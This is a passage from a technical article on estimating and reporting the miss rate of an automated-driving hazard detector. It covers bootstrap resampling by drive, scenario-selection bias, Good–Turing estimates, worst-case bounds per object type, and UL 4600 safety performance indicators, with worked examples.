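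Encounters can be correlated too. Fifty-nine runs past the same pallet on one afternoon are evidence about that pallet in that light. On the road, all encounters in one drive share the weather, camera and lens condition.

When there are some misses, resampling shows how much this matters. The bootstrap by drive works like this:

1. List the drives in the test with their encounters and misses.
2. Draw the same number of drives at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
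3. Calculate the miss rate of the drawn set.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

Suppose a test has 40 drives with five encounters each, and the detector misses every object in the four foggy drives and none in the others. It has missed 20 of 200, or 10 per cent. Resampling single encounters gives a range of roughly 6 to 15 per cent, while resampling whole drives gives 2.5 to 20 per cent. The wider range is the right one to report because the test contained only four foggy drives.

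Resampling fails when the test has no misses, because every resampled set then has none either and the range runs from zero to zero. The developer has to go back to the formula and count the largest unit within which results may be linked, such as a drive. Forty drives without a miss give an upper bound of 7 per cent, while treating 200 encounters as independent would give 1.5 per cent.

### The tester chose the unfamiliar objects

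The bounds also assume that the test encounters are a random sample of those on the road, but on a track somebody picks the objects. This objection is harder to answer, and it applies even to a test with hundreds of independent encounters.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, make this point about tests built from chosen driving scenarios. Covering every scenario in a catalogue leaves the remaining risk unknown, because it doesn't include how often each scenario occurs. Applied to a detector, their formula is

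miss rate on the road = sum over object types of (miss rate for the type × its share of encounters)

The invented figures below show the same detector on two roads.

| Object type | Missed | Share of the test | Share on a motorway | Share on a forest road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost cargo | 2% | One third | 80% | 20% |
| Overturned vehicles | 10% | One third | 15% | 5% |
| Large animals | 30% | One third | 5% | 75% |
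| **Overall miss rate** | | **14%** | **4.6%** | **23.4%** |

The test result of 14 per cent is wrong for both roads. A developer with good data on the shares can reweight the result, but Zhao and colleagues warn that the mix changes over time, for instance with new roads and roadworks.

Reweighting can't correct for a type of object that was missing from the test. Suppose the detector misses 5 per cent of every type in the test, but one encounter in 20 on the road involves an untested type that it always misses. The true miss rate is then almost 10 per cent. More runs with the same objects would only narrow the interval around the incorrect estimate of 5 per cent.

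Simulation can add variety cheaply, but the developer has to show that simulated misses match real ones. Zhao and colleagues require the simulated and real failure rates to agree within a stated margin. They acknowledge that when failures are rare, a small real sample will usually contain none. If the true miss rate is 5 per cent, there is a 36 per cent chance that 20 real encounters contain no miss, and a simulator that wrongly produces no misses would then appear to agree perfectly.

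### Fleet samples, worst cases and surprises in service

One option is for the developer to take every relevant encounter from a fixed period of fleet recordings and run the frozen network and detector on all of them. The mix of encounters then matches what occurred on those roads in those months. The search for encounters must not depend on the detector's score, or the sample will leave out objects the detector misses. At one encounter per 50 hours, such samples are also small.

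A fleet sample gives a rough idea of how much is still unseen. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of types that appeared exactly once divided by the total number of encounters. If 14 of 200 encounters involved a type that appeared only once, the estimate is that about 7 per cent of future encounters will involve a type absent from the sample. This figure depends on how finely the developer divides encounters into types, and it relies on future conditions being similar to those during sampling.

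Another reply is to report the miss rate for each type and base the claim on the worst. The overall miss rate can't exceed the highest of the separate rates, even if the mix of tested types changes. For ten types and a limit of 5 per cent, this takes 590 encounters without a miss, 59 for each type. The developer doesn't need to raise the confidence level because it ran ten tests, since a type with a miss rate above the limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing its own test. But the worst-case figure may be far above the true average, and it covers only types that someone thought to test. A type such as "large animals" is also broad, so a detector that flags every horse may miss a moose.

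The remaining reply is to assume that surprises will happen and require the operator to count them. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators for this purpose (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*). Each indicator is tied to a claim in the safety case and compares a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds and the operator has to act. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) distinguishes leading indicators, such as the number of pedestrians that a single sensor channel misses, from lagging ones, such as collisions.

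For the example vehicle, an indicator could be the number of missed hazardous errors per month across the fleet. At the claimed rate of 0.0003 an hour, a hundred vehicles that each drive 2,000 hours a year would average five a month. If the threshold were ten, a fleet at the claimed rate would reach it in about 3 per cent of months. If the rate doubled, the fleet would reach it in about 54 per cent of months, so the operator would probably detect the change within two or three months, after 20 or 30 such errors.

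The count again includes only the misses that someone finds. Selva Kumar (2024), in *Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation*, tried indicators based on UL 4600 in the CARLA simulator, partly by comparing two driving systems. The indicators picked out hazards such as driving too close to the car ahead, but they also produced false positives and false negatives, and their thresholds needed tuning. In one scene both systems missed a bicycle, and comparing their lists of objects can't reveal a miss they share. Ratiu and colleagues propose a further set of indicators to check that the first set performs as expected.

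Indicators can show that a claim has become false, but they can't justify the claim on the day of release. The operator can limit the harm in the meantime by starting with a few vehicles and adding more as the hours without a miss build up.

### What a reviewer needs to check the rate

According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, UL 4600 requires claims about perception performance to be based on at least the false negative and false positive rates. A reviewer who wants to recalculate an hourly rate needs much more information than these two rates. The right-hand column gives those details for the example with recordings and staged encounters.

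| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | What counts as one case, which errors are hazardous, and when an alarm is too late | One encounter; an alarm counts if it leaves room to stop |
| Threshold | Its value, the data that fixed it, and the versions of the network and detector | Set on separate ordinary driving for 36 false alarm frames an hour, then frozen |
| Exposure | Hours, places, seasons and weather, and who chose the test objects and how | 5,000 recorded hours over one year; 300 staged encounters, each with a different object, chosen by a separate team |
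| Counts | Encounters, hazardous errors, misses and false alarms separately, how people searched for misses, and any earlier failed tests | 100 encounters in the recordings; no missed hazardous error in the 300 staged ones; no earlier test |
| Interval | The upper bound, its confidence level and how the levels of separate bounds combine | Below 0.0003 an hour; two bounds at 97.5 per cent, together at least 95 |
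| Dependence | Which cases the calculation treats as independent, and the evidence for it | Staged encounters independent of one another, spread over 30 days; miss rate on the track assumed to equal that on the road |
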